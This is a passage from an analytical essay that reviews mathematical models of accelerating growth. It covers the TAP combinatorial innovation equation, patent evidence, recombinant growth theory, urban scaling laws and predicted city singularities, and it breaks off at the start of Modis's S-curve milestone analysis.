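- M(t) is the number of different items at step t. The items may be tools, patents, songs or molecules.
- μ is the share of items that disappear at each step, as carriages and harness shops did after the arrival of the car.
- C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M(t). Ten items, for example, give 45 pairs and 120 triples.
- αᵢ is the share of those combinations that produce something new in one step. It usually falls as i rises, because many items are harder to fit together than two.
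- Σ adds up the results for every i from 2 (pairs) to M(t) (everything at once). Some versions start at i = 1, which allows people to improve a single item without combining it.

Suppose every combination succeeds and nothing disappears, so every α is 1 and μ is 0. The equation then reduces to M(t+1) = 2^M(t) − 1, so each step moves the current total into an exponent. Two items have one combination, which makes three items after the first step. Three items have three pairs and one triple, which makes seven. Seven items have 120 combinations, which makes 127, and the step after that gives about 10^38. The fifth step gives roughly 2 to the power of 10^38, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe.

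The sequence includes some items more than once, because the original pair counts as a new combination at every step. Without the repeats, Cortês and colleagues get 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17. These numbers are smaller but grow just as explosively.

### Why the count blows up

Low success rates don't prevent the explosion. Suppose that every combination has the same small chance of success. Each new item at least doubles the number of combinations, because the old ones remain available and the new item can join each of them. With at least twice as many combinations, the next item takes at most half as long to appear. If the first new item takes 100 steps, the second takes at most 50 and the third at most 25, so infinitely many items would arrive within 200 steps. Cortês and colleagues simulated this case with two starting items and α = 0.01, and the explosion came after 85 steps.

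Steel and colleagues proved that combining items in pairs is enough for a blow-up. If there are two items at first and each pair produces a new item once per unit of time on average, the third item takes an average of 1 unit to appear, the fourth another 1/3, the fifth 1/6 and the sixth 1/10. This series adds up to 2, so the number of items becomes infinite after an average of two units of time. If people could only modify single items, the number would grow exponentially but never blow up.

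The TAP equation works in steps of fixed length, so it never reaches infinity. The blow-up appears only when time is continuous. Like Ord's delays, the fixed steps rule out a literal infinity but not the jump from 127 to 10^38.

### A long plateau with little warning

When success rates are low, the equation produces a long plateau and then an almost vertical rise. Lowering the rates further mostly lengthens the plateau. Cortês and colleagues found a blow-up after 144 steps when each extra ingredient made success 100 times less likely, and after 1,392 steps when it made success 1,000 times less likely.

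Losing old items makes surprisingly little difference. In the case that took 85 steps without loss, the critical loss rate is 0.005 per step. Above it the items die out, and below it they explode:

| Share of items lost per step | Steps to blow-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 94 |
| 0.004 | 167 |
| 0.0049 | 327 |
| 0.00499 | 504 |
| 0.004999 | 686 |
| 0.01 | never |

Each time the gap between the loss rate and the critical rate shrinks tenfold, the delay grows by only 160 to 180 steps. A society would have to forget things at almost exactly the rate it invents them for loss to hold technology back for long.

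Chance matters more when there are few goods. Steel and colleagues ran a random version of the model ten times, starting with ten goods and a loss rate of 1% per step. Seven runs exploded and three lost everything. A run could still explode or die out until it had about 100 goods, after which it soon exploded. They also proved that every run must end in explosion or extinction, but this result depends on the model having no ceiling at which the number of goods could settle.

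Cortês and colleagues also studied a two-scale version, in which people often improve single items and only rarely combine them. In their example, improvements add 1% to the number of items at each step, and each combination has a one-in-a-million chance. The number of items grows almost exponentially for about 210 steps, reaches 17, and then explodes. The hypothesis is hard to test before the explosion, because a long stretch of such growth also fits a model with no blow-up.

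### The Industrial Revolution as a combinatorial take-off

World income per person barely changed for most of history and shot up after about 1800. Scholars have credited Calvinism, English institutions after 1688, a new respect for commerce and many other special causes. Koppl and colleagues think none of these is necessary. People have made composite tools, such as a blade fixed to a handle, for about 300,000 years. If each combination always had the same low chance of success, a very long stagnation would inevitably end in a take-off. On this account, the take-off came in England largely by accident. As in Kremer's model, incomes rose only once technology grew faster than the population.

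To compare this with history, they allowed combinations of up to four goods and made world output proportional to the number of kinds of goods, for given amounts of capital and labour. The result roughly follows estimates of world output from AD 1 to 2015.

This fit is weak evidence. The model has nine parameters, including the success rate, which largely determines when the take-off happens. It also uses historical estimates of population instead of predicting it, so part of the rise in output comes from those estimates. M is evidently not a literal count of goods, since the model begins with 50 or 88 kinds in AD 1, whereas Steel and colleagues suppose that people in Mesopotamia had perhaps thousands of kinds of tools 3,000 years earlier.

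The model also leaves more room for special causes than Koppl and colleagues suggest. They accept that rulers who seize property discourage invention, and retell a Roman story in which an emperor kills the inventor of unbreakable glass to protect the price of gold. But they argue that even a very low success rate eventually leads to take-off. In Steel and colleagues' formula for a world without loss, however, the expected wait is inversely proportional to the overall success rate. A society that halved its success rate would wait twice as long, which on this timescale could mean many thousands of years. Good institutions could therefore explain why the take-off happened when and where it did.

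### Which combinations produce which curve

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025), Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto connect the TAP equation to hyperbolic growth. They treat time as continuous and choose which combinations count for each kind of data. If only pairs count, growth is proportional to the number of pairs, which is about N²/2 for N items. That gives N' = cN², the same hyperbolic growth equation as in the population models. They apply it to world population on the grounds that reproduction takes two people. This mechanism is hard to accept, because people have children with one partner or a few, so doubling the population doubles the number of couples rather than quadrupling it. Kremer's loop of people, ideas and food gives the same equation through a more plausible mechanism.

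If combinations of every size count, and each extra ingredient multiplies the chance of success by α, the equation becomes

M' = ν(1 + α)^M

where ν sets the unit of time. Each new item now multiplies the rate of innovation by 1 + α. If r is that rate, then r' = βr², with β = ln(1 + α), so the rate grows hyperbolically, while the number of items goes to infinity only as a logarithm. Bellina and colleagues fit this version to milestone series. Some earlier writers had taken the hyperbolas for milestones and for population as signs of a single process. In this framework they are different, because one describes a yearly rate and the other a total.

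Their singularity dates vary widely. Two milestone series give 2058 and 2016, world population gives 2084, and world output gives 2048. The 2016 date had already passed when they wrote, and they attribute the early date to that series ending early. They conclude that we can learn almost nothing about real limits to growth from such dates, because the equations contain no limits and the infinity disappears when the models run in discrete steps. For one of the milestone series, their stepwise calculation puts the next two milestones in about 2045 and 2065, so the series continues past the 2058 singularity.

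They are right for steps of fixed length, such as years. But in the milestone calculation each step lasts until the next milestone, and each gap is about two-thirds as long as the one before. If this pattern continued, the gaps would add up to a finite total, and infinitely many milestones would occur before about 2103. Bellina and colleagues call even the 2065 milestone purely speculative, so they would not endorse the 2103 date. Working in steps removes an infinity only if the steps cannot become arbitrarily short, as in Ord's argument.

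### Patents as a test

Patents are the best available record of how inventions combine technologies. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. Examiners give each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. One of the roughly 161,000 codes covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. When the patent office adds a code, it also relabels older patents, which keeps the codes consistent across two centuries.

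Of these patents, 77% combine at least two codes. Nearly half of 19th-century patents had only one code, but the share has since fallen to about 12%. The numbers of patents, codes and combinations of codes all grew exponentially until about 1870. New codes then became much rarer, while patents and combinations kept growing together. Throughout the period, about 60% of new patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used.

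These figures strongly support the claim that people invent by combining what they already have, but give much less support to the idea that the number of inventions follows the number of possible combinations. The existing codes allow about 13 billion pairs and 700 trillion triples, and Youn and colleagues found that only a small subset of the possible combinations had become inventions. The gap between the two widened over time. If the number of possible combinations drove the pace of invention, patents should have multiplied along with it, but the number of new combinations kept pace with the number of patents.

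Bellina and colleagues explain why patents have grown only exponentially. In their model, codes are the ingredients and patents are the products, and the number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes:

P ∝ e^(βC)

where P is the number of patents and C the number of codes. The number of codes grew roughly in a straight line until 1980, so patents grew exponentially with time. With about 160,600 codes in 2020, the fitted curve gives some 821 new patents for each new code. There is no singularity, because the feedback is missing. In the TAP equation every product immediately becomes an ingredient, but here a flood of patents does not speed up the arrival of codes. Bellina and colleagues take the straight line from the data and do not explain it, so the model leaves open why basic technologies appear so steadily.

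Other researchers have seen growth towards a singularity in the same records. In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) divided US patents into three periods. During the industrial revolution, the yearly gain in patents was roughly proportional to the total number of patents. For most of the following century it was roughly proportional to the square root of the total, and in the last few decades to the total raised to a power between 1.5 and 2. They fitted a near-hyperbola to the years after 1980, and the fitted curve reaches a singularity in 2027.

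They dropped this fit from the version published two years later, and there are good reasons to distrust it. The fit covers only 30 years, and they warned that economic conditions and patent-office policy affect the numbers. It also implies that the total would be growing by about 12% a year by 2020, more than six times the 1980 rate. Bellina and colleagues, whose data run to 2020, instead describe exponential growth since about 1900.

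### Obsolete inventions and scarce resources

*On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) presents a model of innovation in which inventors stop using old inventions. In the model, each new invention combines k earlier ones, and the chance that an old invention is still useful falls as more inventions follow it.

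If that chance falls as a power law with exponent γ, the number of inventions N grows as

N' ∝ N^(k(1−γ))

and blows up if k(1 − γ) is greater than 1. When inventors combine pairs, γ must be below one half. When they combine triples, it must be below two-thirds. Richer combinations can therefore make up for faster ageing.

If the chance falls exponentially, there is no singularity for any k. Inventors draw only on recent inventions, and older ones fall into what Solé and colleagues call a "black hole" of obsolete technology. In their example, the usable stock never exceeds the equivalent of 500,000 fully usable inventions, however many exist, so new ones eventually arrive at a constant rate. The early part of the curve is still close to a hyperbola, so fitting a hyperbola to it would give a date for a singularity that the model doesn't have.

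This seems to contradict the finding of Cortês and colleagues that loss hardly matters because the two models measure age differently. In the TAP equation, a fixed share of items disappears at each step. When the number of items doubles, the losses double too, but the number of pairs roughly quadruples, so inventions outpace losses. Solé and colleagues measure an invention's age by the number of later inventions, so faster invention also makes old technology obsolete faster. The more realistic assumption probably varies by technology. A new phone chip may displace the last one within a few years, while the wheel and the screw have remained useful through many later inventions.

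Shortages can also end the explosion. Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, objects that the TAP equation assumes unlimited resources, and proposes a version in which production uses up a resource that regrows. If the resource regrows fast enough, the number of items takes off and stays high. With slower regrowth, the number rises and falls in cycles as the resource runs down and recovers, and with still slower regrowth it collapses after a brief rise. The model also puts a fixed ceiling on the number of items, so the number stays finite by assumption. The three outcomes are more informative, because the same combinatorial process produces all of them, depending only on how fast the resource regrows.

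### Possible combinations and useful ones

Most combinations are worthless. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) retells a remark about the vast number of possible combinations that the economist George Akerlof reportedly made at a seminar: "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" Youn and colleagues mention exploding prosthetics and espresso-making toothbrushes. If the useful share is tiny, or shrinks as the possibilities multiply, the size of the adjacent possible may be a poor guide to the pace of innovation.

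Koppl and colleagues reply that their equation counts only goods that add value. People don't keep making products that are worth less than the labour and materials they require, so chicken ice cream is never counted in M. An arbitrarily low success rate delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

The reply accounts for the useless combinations but not for the work of finding the useful ones. In the TAP equation, the success rate depends on how many items go into a combination, not on how many other combinations remain untested. If there are a billion times as many candidates, a billion times as many succeed, as though the number of people testing them had grown to match. The equation also gives a failed combination the same chance again at every later step, so no combination is permanently useless. Cortês and colleagues mention a possible version in which the number of inventors limits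 how many ideas people can test, but leave it for future work.

The economist Martin Weitzman had already built such a limit into a growth model. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to obtain better ones. He concludes that the ultimate limit to growth is our ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form". Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, set out the mechanism in continuous time. Let A be the stock of useful ideas, H the number of new combinations per year, Y total output and s the share of output that goes to research. Each combination then receives sY/H of research spending, and its probability of success, π, rises with that amount:

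A' = H π(sY/H)

As the combinations multiply, the spending on each one falls towards zero. For very small amounts, the probability is proportional to the spending, so π is about p × sY/H, where p is a constant. H then cancels out:

A' = p s Y

The equation now depends only on the research budget, not on the number of combinations. Output cannot grow faster than knowledge in this model, so in the long run both grow at the same steady exponential rate. But Tsur and Zemel show that an economy that chooses its research spending optimally will stagnate if it starts with too little capital or if the long-run return on investment is too low to make postponing consumption worthwhile.

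Jones also arrives at exponential growth, but through the value of ideas instead of the cost of testing them. N ingredients can be combined into 2^N recipes, each with a random value, and only the best recipe matters. If very high values are rare enough, as in a normal or exponential distribution, the best value rises extremely slowly with the number of recipes. For the exponential distribution, it grows as the logarithm of that number, and therefore in proportion to N. Going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the number of recipes from about a thousand to about a million, but the best recipe becomes only about twice as good. If the number of ingredients that researchers have explored grows exponentially, so does productivity, even though the number of recipes grows much faster.

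This depends on how rare very good ideas are. If the values of ideas followed a Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are much more common, the same growth in ingredients would make productivity grow as a double exponential. Steady growth would require only a constant flow of valuable ideas, because each success would be large. With a thinner tail, successes are smaller, so steady growth requires more of them each year. Jones finds some support for the thinner tail in the sharp rise of yearly patents and publications, but this evidence is indirect, since they may also have multiplied because researchers have stronger incentives to produce them.

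Weitzman's result depends on the cost of turning a combination into a useful idea, which in his model cannot fall below a fixed minimum, 1/p. If knowledge also made research cheaper, so that p rose as some positive power of A, A' would grow faster than A and the blow-up would return.

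## The view that growing cities must innovate ever faster or collapse

The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West are the best-known proponents of this view, in which complexity is measured by the number of contacts among a city's residents. In this view, contacts multiply faster than the population as a city grows. The extra contacts make each resident more productive, and the extra output lets the city grow faster still. The city heads for a singularity that it can avoid only through a major innovation, after which the next innovation has to come sooner. In the models of recombination, by contrast, existing technologies speed up the making of new ones.

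### What grows faster than the city

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, collected figures for hundreds of cities in the United States, Europe and China. They treated a city as a single labour market, so an American city includes the suburbs from which people commute. For each quantity they fitted the formula

Y = Y0 N^β

where N is the city's population, Y is the city's total of wages, patents or anything else, and Y0 is a constant. If β is 1, the amount per person is the same in cities of every size. If β is above 1, which is superlinear scaling, people in larger cities have more of it each.

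| Quantity | Cities | β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US | 1.27 | +21% |
| New AIDS cases | US | 1.23 | +17% |
| Serious crimes | US | 1.16 | +12% |
| Economic output | China | 1.15 | +11% |
| Total wages | US | 1.12 | +9% |
| Housing units | US | 1.00 | none |
| Length of electrical cables | Germany | 0.87 | −9% |
| Road surface | Germany | 0.83 | −11% |
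| Petrol stations | US | 0.77 | −15% |

Things that each person needs one of, such as a home or a job, have exponents close to 1. Roads and cables have exponents of around 0.8, because people in large cities share them more. Wages, inventions, crime and infectious disease depend on people meeting one another, and their exponents mostly lie between 1.1 and 1.3. Walking speed also rises with city size, with an exponent of 0.09. Animals show the opposite pattern, with an elephant's heart beating more slowly than a mouse's.

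### Why contacts might rise with city size

*The Origins of Scaling in Cities* (Bettencourt, 2013) derives the exponents from geometry. Suppose that a city of N people covers an area A, and that each resident meets a number of people proportional to the population density, N/A. If a contact is worth as much in a large city as in a small one, income per person is also proportional to N/A. Residents must be able to afford to travel anywhere in the city, and the cost of travel rises with the city's diameter, which is proportional to √A. Setting income equal to this cost gives A ∝ N^(2/3). Contacts per person then grow as N^(1/3), and total output as N^(4/3).

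That exponent, 1.33, is too high. Bettencourt corrects it by assuming that people meet in streets and other shared spaces, so the density that matters is the number of people per unit of network area. As the city grows, each new resident needs an extra stretch of network about as long as the distance between neighbours, √(A/N). The total network area is then proportional to N√(A/N), or N^(5/6). Dividing the population by this area gives contacts per person proportional to N^(1/6), and total output proportional to N^(7/6). In a city with twice the population, contacts and output per person are both about 12% higher.

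The theory predicts an exponent of 0.833 for road lanes, which agrees well with the 0.849 ± 0.038 measured across 415 American urban areas. Its prediction of 1.167 for output is less accurate, and falls outside the 1.126 ± 0.023 that Bettencourt measured for 363 metropolitan areas. The theory gets the direction and rough size right, but the date of a blow-up depends on β − 1, so a small error in β changes the date a great deal.

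### The growth equation

To turn the exponents into a forecast, Bettencourt and Lobo's team divided a city's resources between two uses. Maintaining one person costs R per year, and adding one person costs E. If the city spends everything it has,

Y = RN + E dN/dt

Substituting Y0 N^β for Y and rearranging gives

dN/dt = (Y0/E)N^β − (R/E)N

The percentage growth rate is therefore (Y0 N^(β−1) − R)/E, the surplus per person divided by the cost of a new person.

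If β is below 1, the surplus per person shrinks as the city grows. Growth stops when the surplus reaches zero, at a population of (Y0/R)^(1/(1−β)). The same equation explains why animals stop growing, because their energy intake scales with body mass to an exponent of about 3/4, while the energy needed to maintain their cells scales with an exponent of 1. If β equals 1, the surplus per person stays constant and the city grows exponentially.

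If β is above 1, the surplus per person rises with size, and the outcome depends on where the city starts. Below a threshold population

N* = (R/Y0)^(1/(β−1))

the city cannot cover its maintenance costs and shrinks. Above the threshold, it grows faster and faster, and its population becomes infinite after a time

tc = −[E/((β−1)R)] ln[1 − (N*/N)^(β−1)]

where N is now the population at the start. For a city far above the threshold, maintenance costs hardly matter. The equation then reduces to the basic growth law with ε = β − 1, and tc is proportional to N^(1−β).

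Bettencourt and colleagues interpret E/R as the time a person takes to become productive, about 20 years, and estimate that a city of a million people has about 50 years before its singularity. The 50-year estimate corresponds to a β of about 1.1 and a threshold of a single person. If a settlement needed 1,000 people to sustain itself, the formula would give 139 years. Much urban growth also comes from adults who move in, and a city does not have to spend 20 years raising them. In his talk *The Universal Laws of Growth and Pace*, West (2017) put the number of people arriving in the world's cities at a million a week.

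The equation also assumes that an extra resident costs the same in a city of any size, but Bettencourt and colleagues found that housing costs rise with city size roughly as wages do. They showed that the equation still produces a singularity if R varies. If R and E both rose in proportion to N^(β−1), however, the extra costs would cancel the extra output and the city would grow exponentially. The singularity therefore depends on costs as much as on the exponent for output, but Bettencourt and colleagues measured costs much less thoroughly.

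### Shortage, collapse and the next innovation

Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a city on this curve must run short of resources before the singularity date, because its demand grows without limit while supply is limited. The shortage lowers Y0, the city's output from a given number of people, and this raises the threshold N*. With β at 1.1, halving Y0 raises the threshold 1,024-fold. A threshold of 1,000 people would rise to 1,024,000, so a city of a million would be too small to sustain itself and would stagnate and then collapse. Sandberg calls this kind of event a complexity disaster. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, by contrast, attributes collapse to complexity itself, which takes more and more resources to maintain.

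A city can escape the singularity through an innovation large enough to change the constants in the equation, which puts it on a new curve with a later singularity date. But it starts the new curve with more people than last time, and tc is proportional to N^(1−β), so the new cycle is shorter. With β at 1.1, a city ten times as large has cycles about 21% shorter.

As evidence, Bettencourt and colleagues cite New York, whose population grew in bursts. The growth rate rose during each burst and fell briefly between bursts. The bursts became shorter as the city grew, in a way that fits the formula with β at 1.09. This evidence comes from a handful of bursts in one city, and the researchers had to decide where each burst began and ended.

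An innovation postpones the singularity only if the reset slows the city's growth, as happened in New York between the bursts. The formula for tc depends only on the current population and the constants, so if the constants stay the same, the "new" cycle is the rest of the old curve. An innovation that makes people more productive raises Y0, which brings the singularity closer. Johansen and Sornette's claim that innovation helps produce the singularity thus applies to this model too, even though innovation here also relieves the shortage that would have caused a collapse.

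West nevertheless thinks that resets only delay collapse. On the podcast The Great Simplification, he said that the ever faster pace of life eventually leads to a "socioeconomic heart attack". He said replacing fossil fuels would help greatly but not be enough, because the same social dynamics would recreate the problem. In his opinion, people would have to change how they interact and form communities.

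### Whether resets can go on for ever

If each cycle is shorter than the last, infinitely many cycles may fit into a finite time. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, say this does not happen for β between 1 and 2, because the cycle lengths then have an infinite sum. A civilisation could therefore, in theory, survive for ever if it always innovated in time.

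Their claim holds if each cycle adds the same number of people. The population at the start of the nth cycle is then proportional to n, and the cycle's length is proportional to 1/n^(β−1). The sum of the cycle lengths is infinite whenever β is at most 2. With β at 1.15, the hundredth cycle is still half as long as the first.

If each cycle doubles the population, the result is different. Every cycle is then shorter than the one before by the same factor, 2^(−(β−1)), and the total is

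t1 / (1 − 2^(−(β−1)))

where t1 is the length of the first cycle. This is finite for any β above 1. At 1.15, each cycle is about 10% shorter than the last, and all of them together take only 10.1 times as long as the first. If the first lasts 50 years, infinitely many innovations have to arrive within about 507 years. The hundredth cycle is about 30,000 times shorter than the first.

The theory describes cities that grow faster than exponentially, so a population that doubles in each cycle, or multiplies by some other fixed factor, fits it much better than one that gains a fixed number of people. A city that adds a fixed number in slightly shorter cycles each time grows, in the long run, as time to the power 1.18, which is barely faster than a straight line and much slower than an exponential. Resets therefore cannot continue forever if the population keeps multiplying by a fixed factor in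 each cycle and the constants stay the same. They could continue if each reset also slowed growth. If β is 1.15 and the population doubles in each cycle, an innovation that made each cycle 11% longer than the formula gives would cancel the shortening completely.

### Asymptotic burnout

Wong and Bartlett extend the theory from cities to whole civilisations. They suggest that the internet may turn the world into a single "global city", in which people interact regardless of where they live. Its output and energy use would also scale with β above 1, and the world would then face its own series of singularities at shrinking intervals.

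Innovation takes time, partly because people have to learn. Eventually the interval between required innovations becomes shorter than the time the civilisation needs to innovate, and missing a single deadline would probably set it back. Wong and Bartlett call this asymptotic burnout. They think it would happen even if the cycle lengths had an infinite sum, because wars, disasters and misinformation can delay an innovation, and as the intervals shrink, smaller delays are enough to cause burnout. If artificial agents came to dominate communication and pushed β above 2, the sum would be finite even on their assumption of fixed additions, and the civilisation could not continue past a definite date.

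Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilisation that understood its situation could save itself by giving up growth in favour of stability, which they call a homeostatic awakening. As small-scale precedents they mention the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the moratorium on whaling and the fall in the number of nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000. But in each case people gave up one harmful activity, not growth in general. Wong and Bartlett offer the idea mainly as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the question of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. In their account, civilisations either keep growing and burn out or stop expanding and survive. They say there is no evidence for this yet.

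The idea of a global city is the weakest step in the argument. Bettencourt derived the exponent β from the cost of travel and the space that roads take up, and online contact removes both constraints. Without them, the theory no longer gives a value for β. People who can reach everyone may have many more contacts, or they may already have as many as they can manage, in which case adding more people would not increase the number of contacts each person has.

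With the observed exponents, the cycles also shorten very slowly as a city grows. If a city of a million has a 50-year cycle and β is 1.1, a global city of 8 billion has a cycle of about 20 years. In a talk summarised by the Santa Fe Institute, West said that people would eventually need the equivalent of an industrial revolution every year. By the same formula, that would take about 10^23 people. Yearly revolutions would therefore have to come from changes in Y0, R or E, and the theory has no rule for how these change. According to Hinssen (2026), in *The Scaling Laws That Govern Everything, Including Companies*, West believes that people are at or near the limit of how fast they can adapt. He may be right, but this is a claim about human psychology that the scaling exponents neither support nor contradict.

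### Companies grow more slowly as they age

Bettencourt and colleagues wrote in 2007 that their conclusions probably applied to companies as well, but later data suggested otherwise. In *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (2021), Zhang, Kempes, West and colleagues studied 31,553 listed companies in the United States and 3,160 in China. They measured a company's size by its assets, A. Net income grows as A^0.85 in the United States and A^0.83 in China, so larger companies earn less per dollar of assets.

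A company's assets grow through retained income and borrowing. In the United States, debts are on average a fixed share of assets, so growth is simply proportional to net income:

dA/dt ∝ A^0.85

Because the exponent is below 1, the solution is a power of time, A ∝ t^6.7. A more careful calculation gives an exponent of 5.8, which agrees with the data. Such a company grows rapidly when young, but its percentage growth rate falls in inverse proportion to its age. Its growth has no singularity and no maximum size. The stock market as a whole still grows exponentially, probably because new companies constantly replace old ones, Zhang and colleagues think.

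West (2011), in *Why Cities Keep Growing, Corporations and People Always Die*, attributes the difference between cities and companies to how they treat unusual people. Cities tolerate eccentrics and keep adding new kinds of jobs. Companies start out that way, but once they have 50 to 100 employees, administration begins to crowd out creativity. They stick to what has worked, cut research when profits fall, and eventually die.

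Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, examined more than 25,000 listed North American companies and found that half disappear within about ten years. West's explanation implies that companies age, but in these data a company's risk of disappearing in a given year is about the same whether it is young or old. Most of the disappearances are also not failures. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of them, and bankruptcy and liquidation together account for 8%. Companies and cities do differ in how they grow, but that difference does little to explain why companies die.

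### Whether a single city follows the curve

Bettencourt and colleagues obtained their exponents by comparing many cities in the same year. The growth equation uses them to describe one city over many years. This is legitimate only if small cities come to resemble today's large ones as they grow.

Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, tested this with the wages of 1.12 million men in 73 Swedish labour markets from 1990 to 2012. The exponents are for wages per person, so any value above 0 is superlinear. Across cities, the exponent was 0.027 in 1990 and 0.039 in 2012. Within cities over time, it was 0.819, but most of that reflects general economic growth. Adjusting for national output, education, work experience and similar factors reduced it to 0.094, still more than twice the figure across cities. The relationship over time was much less regular in places with fewer than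 about 75,000 inhabitants.

The adjusted figure depends heavily on those adjustments. The number of men in the sample rose steadily in every labour market, and 2.45-fold overall, so larger workforces nearly always came from later years. Any part of economic growth that the adjustments missed would look like an effect of city size.

Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, found an even larger gap in the United States. They followed total wages in 363 metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. The exponent across cities stayed close to 1.13, while the average exponent within a city over time was between 4 and 5. Built-up area shows a smaller gap in the same direction. In each of 19 cities, built-up area grew roughly in proportion to population, an exponent of about 1. Comparing the same cities at a single date gives an exponent of only 0.5 to 0.7,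 because some cities are denser than others for reasons specific to them. The exponent across cities can therefore differ from 1 even if every city's own exponent over time is 1.

The main reply came before their paper. Bettencourt, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time*, argue that exponents over time mix the effect of size with growth that happens everywhere. If wages rise by η per cent a year in cities of every size, and a city's population grows by γ per cent a year, the exponent over time is approximately

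β + η/γ

If β is 1.13, wages rise by 3.5% a year and the population grows by 1% a year, the exponent over time is 4.63, which is consistent with the American figure. If the population grows by only 0.1% a year, the exponent is about 36. A high exponent over time can therefore mean only that a city's population has barely changed.

By this formula, the two exponents should be closest in fast-growing cities, and some evidence supports this. *Urban Scaling of Cities in the Netherlands* (2015) covers about 25 years of data on Dutch cities. It reports no usable relationship in slow-growing cities such as Eindhoven, but an exponent of 1.16 for economic output in fast-growing new towns such as Almere. In *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities*, Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2020) studied more than 5,000 Brazilian cities. When they removed the nationwide trend,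 the exponents for output over time clustered around the exponent across cities, but those for water-pipe length did not.

Marquis and Barthelemy object that such agreement appears only after researchers subtract the national trend, so it does not describe any actual city. The reply explains most of the gap and leaves room for a real effect of size, but it also makes that effect a minor part of a city's economic history. In the American example, when the population grows by 1%, the city's size accounts for 1.13 percentage points of the rise in total wages and the national trend for 3.5. The growth equation omits this trend because it holds Y0 constant between innovations. It therefore leaves out most of the growth and cannot reliably predict when a city's next crisis will come, even if β is correct.

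Burghardt (2022), in *Analyzing urban scaling laws in the United States over 115 years*, found that exponents across cities hardly changed between 1900 and 2015, whereas Y0 changed dramatically. A city in 2015 was much less dense than a city with the same population in 1900. Proponents can cite the stable exponents as evidence of a general law, but this does not settle the matter, because exponents for American wages were just as stable while individual cities followed very different paths. The large change in Y0 is another reason not to treat Y0 as fixed.

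### How far the exponents depend on method

The exponents also depend on how a city's boundary is drawn. Goff reviews several studies of this problem in *Urban Scaling Reconsidered*. Cottineau and colleagues tried about 5,000 definitions of a French city, varying the required density, population and share of commuters. The exponent for a city's area ranged from 0.334 to 1.291, and the scaling of roads changed from sublinear to superlinear when the definition included the outer suburbs. In England and Wales, Arcaute and colleagues found that most of the per-person figures they examined, including several measures of income, had no relationship to city size.

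The standard method of fitting the line is also open to question, because it assumes that cities scatter around the line independently and in a bell curve. Leitão and colleagues, whose work Goff also reviews, tested this on 15 sets of data and found that another model fitted better every time. After the change of method, economic output in the United States and Brazil still scaled superlinearly, but patents in the United Kingdom and across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew only in proportion to population. The patent result matters most for this view, which relies on large cities being more inventive.

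*Urban scaling theory* (Lobo, Bettencourt and Ortman, 2025) attributes part of the dispute to misunderstandings about the theory's nature and purpose. If its purpose is to describe average differences between cities, most of the objections become much weaker. But the forecast of ever faster cycles also requires that a larger population causes higher output. Higher output can also cause population growth, because prosperous cities attract people, especially productive ones. Goff reports that Combes and colleagues tried to separate these effects in France. Wages rose with population density with an exponent of 0.05 before any correction, and 0.02 after allowing for the sorting of workers and for spillovers between neighbouring areas.

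Goff concludes that larger cities raise productivity, but by less than the early studies suggested. If the true β were 1.02 instead of 1.1, the growth equation's estimate for a city of a million people would increase from 50 years to about 760 years.

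## The view that complexity growth is near the midpoint of an S-curve

Growth in complexity could slow without a crisis. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, thinks complexity has grown along an S-curve and is now near the midpoint, after which major changes will come further and further apart. Andrey Korotayev, whose population model appeared earlier, and the systems scientist David LePoire also expect a slowdown. All three rely on lists of dated milestones, so their measure of complexity depends on the gaps between those dates.

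### From a list of dates to jumps in complexity

*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) uses 302 dates from thirteen lists of major events. The lists came from sources including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that get narrower towards the present, so that each bucket held one cluster. The peaks of these clusters became his 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

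To get from dates to complexity, he defined the importance of a milestone:

importance = jump in complexity × years until the next milestone

The idea is that a milestone matters more if it adds more complexity, or if the world then goes longer without another. Modis assumed that the very largest milestones are about equally important. If I is that shared importance and ΔT the wait until the next milestone, the jump in complexity is

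ΔC = I/ΔT

His list dates the industrial revolution to 223 years before 2000, and modern physics, together with radio, the car and the aeroplane, to 100 years before. The gap is 123 years, so with I set to 1, the industrial revolution added 1/123, or 0.008. The next milestone, which combines nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA, came 50 years after modern physics, so modern physics added 1/50, or 0.020. By this measure, modern physics, radio, the car and the aeroplane added two and a half times as much complexity as the steam engine and the political revolutions of its time. The calculation uses only the milestones' dates, so the Internet's value could not be calculated until someone named the next milestone.

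### One past and two futures

Modis fitted two curves to the jumps, using each milestone's number in the list, n, instead of its date. One is an exponential, in which each jump is about 2.1 times as large as the last. The other is the bell-shaped slope of a logistic curve:

ΔC = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(n − n0)))(1 + e^(α(n − n0)))]

Here n0 is the midpoint, and M and α set the curve's height and steepness. Well before the midpoint, the right-hand bracket is close to 1 and the other is close to a pure exponential, so the two curves are almost the same. They separate only near the end of the list. Modis's constants give the following gaps:

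| Milestone | Years to the next one in the list | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
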